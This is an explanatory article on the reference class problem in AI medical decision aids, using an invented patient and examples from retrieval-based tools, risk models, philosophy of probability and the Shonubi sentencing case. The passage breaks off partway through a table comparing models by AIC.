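# How AI decision aids should choose which cases count as similar

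## Why one person can have several different risks

A decision aid is a tool that helps someone make a choice, such as whether to have an operation. Many AI decision aids draw on past cases. Some look up people who resemble the person asking and report what happened to them. Others apply a formula that a developer fitted to thousands of earlier outcomes. In both designs, someone has to decide which past cases count as similar, and that decision can change the advice. Most research on this question comes from medicine, with some from law and insurance.

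Take an invented patient, Ana. She is 71, has diabetes and reduced kidney function, and asks an AI aid how likely a serious complication is after an operation she is considering. The aid has the records of 10,000 people who had the operation, and it could report any of these rates:

| Past patients | Number | Had a serious complication | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who had the operation | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
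| Aged 70 or over | 3,000 | 240 | 8% |
| Reduced kidney function | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| Operated on by Ana's surgeon | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Ana's age band and both her conditions | 25 | 5 | 20% |

Every figure is correct. Suppose Ana would have the operation if its risk were below 10% and would otherwise live with her condition. She would then have it based on the rates for all patients, older patients or her surgeon's patients, but not based on the rates for kidney patients or the 25 closest matches. The figures differ only because each row uses a different *reference class*, the group of past cases whose outcomes the aid uses to estimate Ana's risk.

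### The reference class problem

Philosophers call Ana's difficulty the reference class problem. One case belongs to many groups with different outcome rates, and the data alone do not determine which rate applies to it. The English logician John Venn raised the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who wonders whether to move to Madeira. Suppose nine in ten English people come to harm there, while nine in ten consumptives benefit. The rates support opposite decisions, and he cannot choose between them without figures for English people with consumption. The German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave a simpler medical case, quoted in the blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014). To estimate the chance that a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis will die, one could use the death rate among men of forty or the rate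 among people with tuberculosis.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines the problem more exactly. It arises when a person belongs to two groups, neither group contains the other, and their outcome rates differ. Ana's age group and kidney group fit this definition, with rates of 8% and 12%. Narrowing the search does not remove the problem. The 25 closest matches all belong to the kidney group, but they only partly overlap with her surgeon's 150 patients, so the choice is now between the matches' rate of 20% and the surgeon's rate of 2%.

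Ana's risk cannot be calculated from a group of people exactly like her. Roth and Tolbert explain why with the example of a life insurer that wants to estimate the chance that a customer called Alice will die within a year. The insurer groups past customers by traits such as age, weight and medical conditions, and calculates the share who died. If it includes only people identical to Alice in every respect, the group is empty. It has to include people who differ from her in some way, and there are many ways to choose them, each with its own death rate.

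### Where the choice is made

In software, the choice takes the form of settings, and it helps to compare them across the four main kinds of tool.

| Tool | Database | Features | Weights | How many cases | Outcome and time span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database query | One hospital's records, or a pooled store | The filters someone writes | All or nothing: a patient passes or fails | Everyone who passes | Diagnosis codes and a follow-up window |
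| Case-based reasoning | A case library | The fields that enter the similarity score | Set by experts or tuned on data | A fixed number, or all above a cut-off score | Whatever the library records |
| Language model with retrieved cases | The notes in the search index | Whatever the search picks up from the text | Mostly inside a neural network | A handful, to fit the prompt | Often left to the notes and the question |
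| Fitted risk model | The training data | The predictors | Coefficients estimated from outcomes | All training cases at once | The outcome the developer trained on |

In a database query, a person specifies conditions and the software returns every patient who meets them. Stanford Children's Health (2011) described an early bedside example. A doctor named Frankovich was treating a child with lupus and wanted to know how likely blood clots were. She searched the records of 98 children with lupus whom the hospital had treated between October 2004 and July 2009. Ten had developed clots, and the risk was much higher among children with kidney and pancreatic inflammation. The search took four hours, and the child received an anticlotting drug within 24 hours of admission. Frankovich had chosen the hospital, the years and the features herself, so she knew all the settings behind the answer she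 used.

Longhurst, Harrington and Shah (2014), in *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data*, proposed a button in the record system that would let any clinician draw on other patients' data at the bedside. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019), in *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, thought experts should stay involved, and they set up a consultation service at their medical centre where a small team turns a doctor's question into a query and interprets the result. In their published example, a doctor asked whether people with a first, mildly raised result on a blood test for free light chains (fragments of antibodies) go on to develop cancer. The team had to decide what counted as "mildly raised", and chose 2.1 to 5.0 for one type of chain and 2.7 to 5.0 for the other. They included only adults with no earlier blood cancer, required any related protein test within 30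 days before or after to be normal, and listed the diagnosis codes that would count as blood cancer. They also used three different matching algorithms to restrict the analysis to similar patients. The 760 people with raised results had significantly worse cancer-free survival than 1,012 people with normal ones, and this held after matching. An upper limit of 4.0 instead of 5.0 would have given the team a somewhat different set of people to study.

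A doctor who orders such a consultation gets those definitions along with the answer. It is less clear how much of that information a doctor gets from a tool built into the record system. Epic, an American company that sells medical record software, offers one called Best Care Choices for My Patient, which shows doctors how similar patients responded to the treatments they are considering. It draws on Cosmos, Epic's pooled database, which holds over 300 million patient records according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Advocate Health Adopts Epic Cosmos* (2026). A database that large makes close matches easier to find, but someone still has to define "similar", and much of that has to be decided before a doctor opens the tool.

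Case-based reasoning, an approach to AI that reached medicine around 1990, scores past cases for similarity instead of filtering them. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described it in 1994 as a four-step cycle. The program retrieves past cases that resemble the new one, reuses their solutions, revises the result to fit the new case, and retains the new case for later searches. Retrieval depends on a *similarity measure*, a rule that uses a chosen set of weighted features to score how alike two cases are. The person someone seeks advice about is the *index case*, and the k past cases with the highest similarity scores are its *nearest neighbours*.

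The prototype in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction* finds similar patients and leaves the doctor and patient to draw conclusions from them. In a mock consultation, a doctor entered data on a 40-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes, high blood pressure and high blood lipids, including how long he had had each condition, his blood sugar level and the doses of his five drugs. The program found the ten most similar patients among 10,059. Four of them had developed a complication within five years, which the patient could take as an estimate of his own risk.

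Because the system uses ten neighbours, the answer can only change in steps of ten percentage points, and the eleventh patient has no effect, however close their score is to the tenth's. Doctors may also leave fields blank, so two doctors could get different neighbours for the same patient. And if the system adds new cases to its library, Ana might ask again a month later and get a different figure although her health has not changed.

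### Language models and the arithmetic of likeness

A language model can also work from past cases. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program fetches relevant documents or cases and adds them to the model's prompt before the model writes its answer. The search usually relies on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or records. A neural network produces these lists so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. A computer can then estimate how alike two texts are by calculating how close their embeddings are.

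Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the method. Say the network turns Ana's record into (1, 2, 2), and the records of two past patients, Ben and Carla, into (2, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+a_3b_3}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+a_3^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2+b_3^2}}$$

The similarity equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For Ana and Ben it is (2 + 4 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9, or 0.89. For Ana and Carla it is 5 / (3 × √5), or 0.75, so Ben is Ana's nearest neighbour.

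Suppose a developer gives the third number more weight by multiplying it by three in every record. Ana becomes (1, 2, 6), Ben (2, 2, 3) and Carla (1, 0, 6). Ben's similarity to Ana is now 0.91 and Carla's is 0.95, so Carla is the closer match. If Ben had a complication and Carla did not, an estimate of Ana's risk from her single nearest neighbour would drop from 100% to 0%. In a real embedding, the network's training sets these weights, and the individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) points out that clinical notes often contain autofilled and templated text, so two notes could presumably be close because two clinics use the same form.

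*MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype of this kind, and the prototype's settings show what "similar patients" can mean in practice. Half of the prototype's 36,000 cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care stays, and a program that simulates patients generated the other half. If Ana used it, every patient it presented as similar to her would be either an intensive-care patient or a simulated one. The search combines an embedding score with a keyword score that favours shared diagnoses and treatments. The developers set the balance between the two with a single number, which they tuned on 100 cases and then kept fixed throughout their experiments. They acknowledge that no gold-standard dataset exists for checking whether retrieved patients are similar, so they could tune for better answers but not directly for better matches.

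The number of cases is usually small. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) showed a model five retrieved patients at a time. The paper also used the share of deaths among the five as a risk score on its own, to check the retrieval. This score can take only six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

Some designs make the retrieved patients harder to trace. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) averages the neighbours' embeddings and passes the model only these averages instead of individual records. A reviewer can still list the neighbours offline afterwards, but Ana's doctor could not find out from the model which patients its answer was based on.

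### Risk models that show no cases

With a fitted risk model there are no neighbours to list. A developer takes patients whose outcomes are known, chooses some predictors, and has a program find the formula that best links the two. In logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, the formula for Ana might be:

log-odds of a complication = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × kidney function + b₃ × diabetes

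The log-odds are a rescaled probability, and the program estimates the b's, called coefficients, from all 10,000 patients. The formula then converts Ana's details into a percentage. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that this percentage is the probability of the event in the subgroup of people with the same predictor values, not a measurement of Ana like a blood pressure reading. "Truly individual risks do not exist", they write, because a different set of predictors gives a different subgroup and so a different risk. The formula above leaves out the surgeon, so it groups Ana with everyone of her age and health, whoever operated on them. Roth and Tolbert extend the point to machine learning in general, where they regard training a model as an automatic way of finding groupings.

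The formula also compensates for the shortage of patients like Ana. Only 25 people in the database match her on age band and both conditions, but the regression also uses the other 9,975 by assuming that a given loss of kidney function multiplies the odds of a complication by the same factor at age 50 as at 71. That may be roughly right. If it is wrong, Ana's estimate will be off, and the screen shows no list of past patients that might alert anyone to the error.

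Barreñada and colleagues varied some of the settings for one such model, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They kept the same six predictors throughout but combined 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining measurements and handling missing values, and training data from one of 3 hospitals (in Leuven, Rome and Malmö). This produced 594 versions, all based on fairly ordinary choices, but someone who uses a finished model normally sees only one version.

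Newer models use far more than six predictors. According to Pennic (2025) in *Epic Launches Comet*, Epic's Comet learned from more than 100 billion medical events and estimates disease risk, length of stay and treatment outcomes. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* describes a language model that learns from whole patient records and their later outcomes, so the network learns which notes or phrases matter without anyone specifying them in advance. The developer still chooses which patients the model learns from. The same paper suggests training separate models on a liver cancer registry, on a hospital's intensive-care patients or on a single demographic group, and a patient who belonged to all three could get three different risk estimates.

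### Why accuracy scores leave the choice open

One could try to test the candidates and keep the most accurate. Researchers mostly use three measures for this. A model has good *calibration* if a share r of the cases to which it assigns a risk of r have the outcome. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the case had the outcome and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.

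Two rules can score about equally well on these measures and still give Ana different risks. One rule gives each of the 800 kidney patients a risk of 12% and each of the other 9,200 a risk of 4.4%, the rate in that group. Another uses only age, and gives 8% to the 3,000 patients aged 70 or over and 3.7% to the rest. Both rules are perfectly calibrated on these 10,000 patients, and both have a Brier score of 0.0471, slightly better than the 0.0475 from giving everyone 5%. The age rule has a higher AUROC, 0.59 against 0.56, though both are low. Yet the kidney rule puts Ana at 12% and the age rule puts her at 8%, on opposite sides of her 10% threshold. A rule that used both features would do better than either, but the same problem would arise over whether to include the surgeon, and then over whatever else is in her record.

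All three measures average over a population, and many different ways of spreading 500 complications over 10,000 people are correct on average. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, Stern (2010) noted that valid medical methods often give the same person very different risks. Doctors could attribute the disagreement to statistical noise if each person had one true risk. Stern argued that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the individuals in a population, and that the medical literature had not considered the possibility that people have no such true risk.

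*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) sets out the conditions for treating a group's rate as one person's risk. In its example, a statistician estimates Sam's risk of dying within a year from the death rate among people who match him on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. A statistician who takes probability to be a long-run frequency must believe that these attributes capture everything relevant about Sam, while one who takes it to be a degree of belief only needs to have no other relevant information about him. Even this weaker condition fails for Ana if the aid reports the rate for kidney patients, because her file also includes her age, her diabetes and her surgeon's name.

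Researchers have defended five views of how an aid should choose the group of patients to compare with Ana. Those who follow Reichenbach would use the group that matches her most closely and still has enough patients for a reliable rate. Others would judge similarity by the traits that predict the complication, so diabetes would count in proportion to how much it raises the risk, and eye colour would hardly count. Researchers who study treatment effects look for patients who would respond to the operation as Ana would, because she is choosing whether to have it. Computer scientists working on multicalibration want predictions to agree with the observed rates in a large collection of groups at once, rather than in a single right group. The fifth view is that no group is right in itself, and that the choice depends on what the estimate is for and what the people who must live with the decision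 care about.

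## The view that the closest match with enough data is best

Many people would trust the 20% rate most of Ana's five. It comes from 25 patients who share her age band, diabetes and reduced kidney function, while the 5% rate for everyone mostly reflects people with healthier kidneys. Reichenbach made this preference a rule: use the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996, *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*). One class is narrower than another if it lies wholly inside it, so the 25 matches form a narrower class than the 800 kidney patients, who form a narrower class than the full 10,000.

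### Why narrower groups should predict better

For a long time the rule's defenders relied on its intuitive appeal. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, gives it a proof. Suppose an aid can sort patients into groups but cannot tell the people within a group apart, so it has to give them all the same risk. If a share r of a group has the complication and the aid gives everyone in it a risk of q, the group's Brier score is

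$$r(1-q)^2+(1-r)q^2=r(1-r)+(q-r)^2$$

The aid can change only the last term, which is zero when q equals r, so the best prediction for a group is its own rate. Lower scores are better, and predicting 20% for the 25 matches scores 0.160, compared with 0.166 for the kidney group's 12% and 0.183 for everyone's 5%. The same holds for every group, so finer sorting can never worsen the total score as long as each group gets its own rate. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, credits another philosopher, Wallmann, with a similar justification.

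Thorn proves the result for all *proper* scoring rules, which never give forecasters a reason to report anything but their real estimate. The result fails for some other scores. If errors counted by their plain size instead of their square, the estimate that scored best across the 25 matches would be 0%, because 20 of them had no complication. Thorn grants that plain size has some initial appeal, but a score that rewards telling Ana she faces no risk seems poorly suited to a decision aid.

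The proof also covers the case where a doctor cares more about some patients than others, such as the frail. If the records show who is frail, the aid can treat frail patients as a separate group, and that group's rate is the best figure for them.

The aid also has to know the true rate in every group, which is a harder condition to meet. The 20% is exact for the 25 people in the database, but Ana is not one of them. For her, it is an estimate of the rate among all people like her, and an estimate from 25 people can be far off.

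### How few patients are too few

Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For 5 complications in 25 patients, the interval runs from about 9% to 39%. For the surgeon's 3 in 150, it runs from about 1% to 6%. Ana's 10% threshold falls inside the first interval, so the closest matches don't settle her decision. The surgeon's interval is much narrower, but it is based on patients who may be younger and healthier than Ana.

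Whether narrowing helps depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose the true rate among people like Ana is 20%. An estimate from 25 of them will typically miss it by about 8 percentage points through chance, and the kidney group's 12% also misses it by 8 points, so neither is better. If the true rate is 15%, the estimate from 25 matches will typically miss by 7 points and the kidney group's by only 3. The aid would then need about 140 close matches to estimate the rate better than the kidney group does. Nobody knows the true rate in advance, so it is hard to say when a group is large enough.

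Reichenbach did not say what makes statistics reliable. According to Buchholz, the philosopher Alan Hájek thinks the idea is too vague to define with something like a minimum sample size. Buchholz replies that in prediction, information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions. That standard is reasonable, but a developer can apply it only after testing predictions from groups of different sizes on patients whose outcomes are known.

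A more modern repair avoids the cut-off. In *partial pooling*, the aid combines the narrow group's rate with a wider group's, and the narrow group counts for more as it grows. One way to do this is to treat the wider group as a fixed number of extra patients. If the kidney group's 12% gets the weight of 50 patients, it contributes 6 imaginary complications, and Ana's estimate becomes

$$\frac{5+6}{25+50}\approx 15\%$$

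If there were 250 close matches and 50 had complications, the same method would give an estimate of about 19%, because the real patients would outnumber the imaginary ones.

Someone has to choose the 50. A developer can set it by judgement or have a program estimate it from how much complication rates vary between subgroups of kidney patients. If the subgroups have similar true rates, the wider group gets a large weight, and if their rates are far apart, it gets a small one. A weight of 50 amounts to assuming that the subgroups' true rates typically differ from 12% by four or five points. The developer also has to choose the wider group. The 25 matches belong to several, and Ana's estimate depends on both choices:

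| Wider group | Its rate | Weight of 10 patients | Weight of 50 | Weight of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced kidney function | 12% | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| Aged 70 or over | 8% | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| Everyone who had the operation | 5% | 16% | 10% | 6% |

Two of these combinations would lead Ana to have the operation. Partial pooling makes better use of small groups than a strict cut-off does, but choosing the wider group raises the reference class problem again.

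Thorn has tried to derive the balance between narrow and wide groups without a developer's judgement. In Thorn's example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers. Bill belongs to its ten-person command unit, where the share is known only to be either 20% or 30%. Thorn counts the ways to pick ten soldiers from the company that give each share. About 51.5% of these selections contain two non-commissioned officers and 48.5% contain three, which puts Bill's chance of being one at 24.85%. This treats the command unit as if its members had been picked at random. But people usually single out a group because they expect it to differ from the rest, as doctors do with patients who have diabetes or kidney disease. Rates vary much more among such groups than among randomly chosen ones, so the method gives too much weight to the wider group.

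Pooling does help with an old objection to preferring narrower groups, which is that this preference, taken alone, leads to a group containing only Ana. Its complication rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody will know which until after the operation. Thorn's answer is to use the *expected* rate in such a group, which is the average of its possible rates weighted by their probabilities. With no data on the group itself, that average has to come from a wider group. The pooling formula does this too. With no close matches, it gives (0 + 6) / (0 + 50), or 12%, which is the kidney group's rate.

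### When two close groups disagree

Hájek also objected that many pairs of groups cannot be ranked by narrowness, because neither group contains the other. Ana's 25 matches and her surgeon's 150 patients are one such pair.

Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, turned Reichenbach's rule into a definition that a computer can apply. The program lists every group Ana is known to belong to, with its known rate. For every pair with different rates, it deletes the wider group if one lies inside the other, and otherwise deletes both. Ana's probability is whatever rate is left. Without the surgeon's patients, the program would give her 20%, because the 25 matches lie inside each of the other groups. Adding the surgeon's patients would make it delete both the 20% and the 2%, leaving no rate.

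Kyburg then replaced single rates with intervals. Two intervals conflict only if neither lies inside the other. If they don't conflict, Kyburg uses the more precise one, even if it comes from a broader group. Bacchus and colleagues illustrate this with a magpie called Tweety. If 70% to 80% of birds chirp and somewhere between 0% and 99% of magpies do, the interval for magpies is too wide to be of much use, so it makes sense to use the one for birds.

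The same rule gives Ana an odd result, because one more complication among her matches could make her answer much less precise. The 95% interval for the kidney group is about 10% to 14%, which lies inside the matches' 9% to 39%. If these were the only two groups, her answer would be 10% to 14%. But if six of the 25 matches had had a complication instead of five, their interval would run from about 11% to 43%. The two intervals would then conflict, so the rule would use the narrower group, the matches, and Ana's answer would be 11% to 43%.

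Intervals don't settle the conflict with the surgeon's patients either, since 1% to 6% and 9% to 39% don't overlap. In such cases Kyburg's definition gives only the range 0% to 100%, which is true of any group. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Fred, who smokes heavily and has high cholesterol. If 9% of heavy smokers and 15% of people with high cholesterol develop heart disease, Kyburg's system gives only 0% to 100% for Fred's chance of developing it. Bacchus and colleagues object that people still need guidance when the evidence conflicts, and that some combination of the two rates would be more reasonable.

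Other formal systems do combine them, in ways that would matter a great deal to Ana. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng later proposed the smallest interval that contains both rates, here 2% to 20%. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, instead constructs a narrower class out of pairs of patients. Each pair has one of the 25 matches and one of the surgeon's 150 patients, which makes 3,750 pairs. Thorn keeps only the pairs in which both patients had a complication or neither did. Ana paired with herself fits that description, whatever happens to her. Both patients had a complication in 5 × 3 = 15 pairs, and neither did in 20 × 147 = 2,940, so the rate is 15 / 2,955, or 0.5%. The general formula for two rates r₁ and r₂ is

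$$\frac{r_1r_2}{r_1r_2+(1-r_1)(1-r_2)}$$

*Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) describes the first program to apply Kyburg's rules. Loui recommends the same formula when two groups conflict and there are no good data on their overlap.

For Ana, 0.5% is hard to believe. It is a quarter of her surgeon's rate, although patients with her conditions have four times the average risk. The formula treats 50% as neutral, so any rate below that counts as evidence against a complication. John Pollock's version starts from an overall rate instead. If that is the 5% for all 10,000 patients, Ana's estimate is about 9%. Thorn objects that Pollock takes the overall rate from the set of all objects, which can produce strange results. If 1% of all objects have some property, and half the members of each of two groups have it, the method estimates that 99% of the objects in both groups have it. In medicine,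 the people who had the operation are a more sensible baseline. Even then, the 9% depends on the assumption that the surgeon's skill and the patient's health affect the risk independently.

| Approach | Ana's risk, given 20% among her matches and 2% among the surgeon's patients |
| --- | --- |
| Reichenbach | No figure until there are data on patients in both groups |
| Kyburg, with intervals | 0% to 100% |
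| Kyburg and Teng | 2% to 20% |
| Pollock, with the 10,000 patients as baseline | 9% |
| Thorn | 0.5% |

Reichenbach's advice to collect more data is the safest, but Ana may have to decide before enough patients like her have seen this surgeon. The approaches that produce a single figure rely on an assumption about how the two groups relate, and neither group's rate can confirm it.

### Groups that should not count

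The rule also needs some limit on what counts as a group. Bacchus and colleagues imagine Eric, a patient with jaundice, in a hospital where 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis. Someone could define a group that contains every jaundiced patient without hepatitis, plus Eric. This group is narrower than the group of all jaundiced patients, has plenty of members, and has a hepatitis rate close to 0%. A doctor who followed Reichenbach's rule literally would conclude that Eric almost certainly doesn't have hepatitis.

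Kyburg and Pollock block examples like this by restricting groups defined by two descriptions joined with "or". Bacchus and colleagues reply that such groups can be useful. Their example is Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease found in two populations, Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from one area. If a doctor knows only that 2% of babies in the two populations combined have the disease, a ban on such groups would prevent the doctor from using that figure.

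Thorn argues in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies* that a narrower group is preferable unless it is contrived, as Eric's is, or there is no evidence for a precise rate in it. Someone still has to recognise which groups are contrived. A developer can rule out Eric's kind by allowing only features that doctors record before the outcome. It is harder to guard against a program that tries thousands of filters and settles on 25 patients who happened to do well. Filters can also shrink a group for no reason, for example by including only patients born on a Tuesday. Wesley Salmon's requirement of homogeneity, discussed in the next section, would forbid this.

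### What happened when doctors and researchers tried it

The lupus case of 2011 shows how quickly a doctor can run out of patients. Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland (2011), in *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era*, explain that the patient, a 13-year-old girl, was losing large amounts of protein in her urine. She also had an inflamed pancreas and antiphospholipid antibodies, which can promote clotting. An anticlotting drug might protect her but could make her bleed. The doctors found no studies of patients in her situation, and a survey of colleagues produced no consensus. Stanford Children's Health reports that the colleagues Frankovich consulted thought the drug probably unnecessary. Her search of the hospital's 98 earlier lupus patients gave these rates:

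| Children with lupus | Had a clot | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10 of 98 | 10% |
| Heavy protein loss at any time | 8 of 36 | 22% |
| Heavy protein loss for more than 60 days | 7 of 23 | 30% |
| Inflamed pancreas | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Antiphospholipid antibodies | 6 of 51 | 12% |

The girl had all three problems, but the published table gives no rate for children who shared all of them. That group could have had at most eight children, because only eight patients had pancreatitis. The 63% is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 86%, although even the low end is three times the rate for the whole cohort. The 12% for children with antibodies is hard to interpret, because the hospital routinely gave them aspirin, which may have prevented some clots.

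The doctors gave her the drug. She developed no clot, and the treatment didn't harm her. But one good outcome can't show that the decision was right, and Frankovich and colleagues admit they may never know whether it was. They argue that the search was more accurate than doctors' memories and pooled opinions, which were the alternative before Stanford set up its consultation service.

A few years later, *Personalized Mortality Prediction Driven by Electronic Medical Data* (Lee, Maslove and Dubin, 2015) tested narrowing on a larger scale, using 17,152 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, where 15.1% of patients had died within 30 days of discharge. For each patient, a program ranked the others by cosine similarity, giving equal weight to every feature, including vital signs, laboratory results, age, diagnosis and other data from the first day in intensive care. The simplest method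 used the death rate among the most similar patients as the predicted risk. The researchers hid a tenth of the patients at a time and predicted their deaths from the rest.

| Similar patients counted | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.759 |
| 20 | 0.783 |
| 50 | 0.796 |
| 100 | 0.797 |
| 200 | 0.792 |
| 500 | 0.779 |

Predictions improved as the program narrowed the group from 500 patients to about 100. They stayed almost the same down to 50 and then got worse, with the steepest fall between 20 patients and 10. At its best, the method clearly beat two standard severity scores, which reached 0.658 and 0.633. This is good evidence for Reichenbach's rule, including its requirement for enough data. But AUROC only measures how well a method ranks patients, so a method could rank Ana correctly and still estimate her risk at 20% when her group's true rate is 12%.

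The best size also depended on the method. Logistic regression did best when fitted to the 6,000 most similar patients, with an AUROC of 0.830. *Patient-Specific Predictive Modeling Using Random Forests* (Lee, 2017), a follow-up by one of the researchers, weakened the case for narrowing. It used the same admissions to test a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Trained on all available patients, the random forest scored 0.839, better than any of the earlier methods, and restricting the training data to similar patients made no significant difference.

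These are old results from a single hospital, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who just counts deaths can account for differences between patients only by leaving out dissimilar ones. A random forest sorts patients by their features as it learns, so it can include them all and still treat them differently. Lee also warns that the best number of similar patients may vary from person to person. To find the best number for Ana, a developer would have to test different numbers on patients like her, and there may be too few of them.

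Buchholz makes a related case for deep neural networks. A record with thousands of features describes a very narrow class of patients, and a large database supplies enough cases for reliable estimates. Older statistical methods tend to fit such data too closely and then predict new cases badly, but some neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Buchholz concludes that they can overcome the trade-off between narrowness and reliability in some settings. This approach still aims for a close match, but it no longer gives the doctor a group of patients to look at and count.

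For very rare conditions, there may be too few cases to calculate a rate. Epic's Look-Alikes tool connects clinicians who have seen similar rare cases, so the comparison can shrink to a single patient. A doctor can learn from a colleague what happened to that patient and which treatments seemed to help, but one patient's history cannot show how common that outcome is.

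## The view that similarity should mean sharing what predicts the outcome

Ana's record also lists her eyes as brown. Suppose ten of her 25 closest matches have brown eyes, and two of those ten had a complication. A rule that only preferred narrower classes would use the ten instead of the 25. Their complication rate is still 20%, but dropping the other 15 useful cases widens the 95% interval from 9–39% to 6–51% and adds no information about Ana's risk.

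Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, proposed a test for which features should narrow a class. A feature C is *statistically relevant* to an outcome B within a class A if

$$P(B \mid A \text{ and } C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

Among everyone who had the operation, reduced kidney function is relevant to complications because the complication rate is 12% for patients who have it and 5% overall. Salmon's own example is the chance that a man called John Smith will be alive in ten years. An estimate should take account of his age, sex, occupation and health, but not his eye colour, licence plate or last initial.

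A class is *homogeneous* if no relevant feature divides it further, and Salmon's rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous class that includes the case. For Ana, a program could start with all 10,000 patients and split them by kidney function, then age, then diabetes, as long as each split changed the complication rate. It might well arrive at the same 25 patients as a search for close matches, but the rule would justify stopping there and ignoring eye colour.

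The rule also excludes the class made up of Eric, the jaundiced patient, and everyone who doesn't have hepatitis. Salmon counts only features that a person could establish without knowing the outcome, and nobody could assemble this class without first finding out who had hepatitis.

Some conflicts remain. Salmon imagines a series of draws from an urn in which a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered draws are red. The second draw is the only one in both classes, so more data cannot settle which rate applies to it. Ana's choice of surgeon raises a similar difficulty. If it is relevant, her 25 matches are not homogeneous, and the rule narrows them to those who had the same surgeon, of whom there may be only one or two.

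Salmon also accepted that people rarely know every relevant feature. Doctors may suspect that something determines which streptococcal infections respond to penicillin without knowing what it is. Salmon called a class *epistemically homogeneous* if people suspect that it contains relevant differences but do not know how to divide it. A decision aid can seldom find a better class than this.

Even for known features, Salmon's definition compares true rates, while an aid has only samples. An aid that follows the definition therefore needs some way to tell whether a feature is relevant or the difference in rates is due to chance. Suppose three of the ten brown-eyed matches had a complication and two of the other 15 did. The rates are now 30% and 13%, so eye colour looks relevant. But if eye colour made no difference, three or more of the five complications would still fall among the brown-eyed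 patients about 30% of the time.

### A drug courier and 117 strangers

Legal scholars took up this problem because of a drug case. In December 1991, customs officers at New York's JFK Airport caught Charles Shonubi, who had flown from Nigeria after swallowing 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, concluded that he had smuggled heroin on seven earlier trips. Federal guidelines tied the sentence to the total quantity, but nobody knew how much he had carried on those trips.

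*United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), the appeal court's final opinion in the case, recounts how Weinstein tried to determine the quantity of heroin. He first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight, which raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. The appeal court threw out the sentence because the law required "specific evidence" of the quantity. Weinstein then obtained records of 117 other Nigerians arrested at JFK for swallowing heroin during the period of Shonubi's trips.

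Experts drew different estimates from those records. The government's expert picked seven of the 117 couriers at random, added up what they had carried, and repeated this 100,000 times. He estimated a 75% chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on his first seven trips. The court's own experts assumed that couriers swallow more as they gain practice, and their two estimates for all eight trips were 1,930 and 1,479 grams. Weinstein settled on a range of 1,000 to 3,000 grams and again imposed a sentence of 151 months. The appeal court rejected this as well, because the records showed what 117 other people had done, not Shonubi. Weinstein then reduced the sentence, as Punch and Jurists reported in *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997).

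Much of the later debate has been about why those 117 people were the right comparison. Buchholz notes that Shonubi also belonged to other groups: all drug smugglers at JFK, all Nigerian smugglers at any airport, and, through his day job, toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge.

### Reference classes as competing models

In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, the legal scholar Edward Cheng (2009) argues that statisticians already have a method for such disputes, because choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A class defined by too many attributes, like a model with too many variables, fits the noise in its data and predicts new cases badly. A class that is too broad, like a model that is too simple, misses real differences.

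Statisticians have scores that balance these errors, and Cheng recommends using one such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here L is the probability the fitted model gives to the outcomes that occurred, and k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data. Lower scores are better. A closer fit raises L and lowers the score, while each extra quantity adds two points. Splitting a class in two therefore lowers the score only if it raises ln L by more than one.

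We can compare Ana's reference classes in this way. Each model below assigns one complication rate to the patients in a class and another to all other patients.

| Model | Rates estimated | AIC | Ana's risk |
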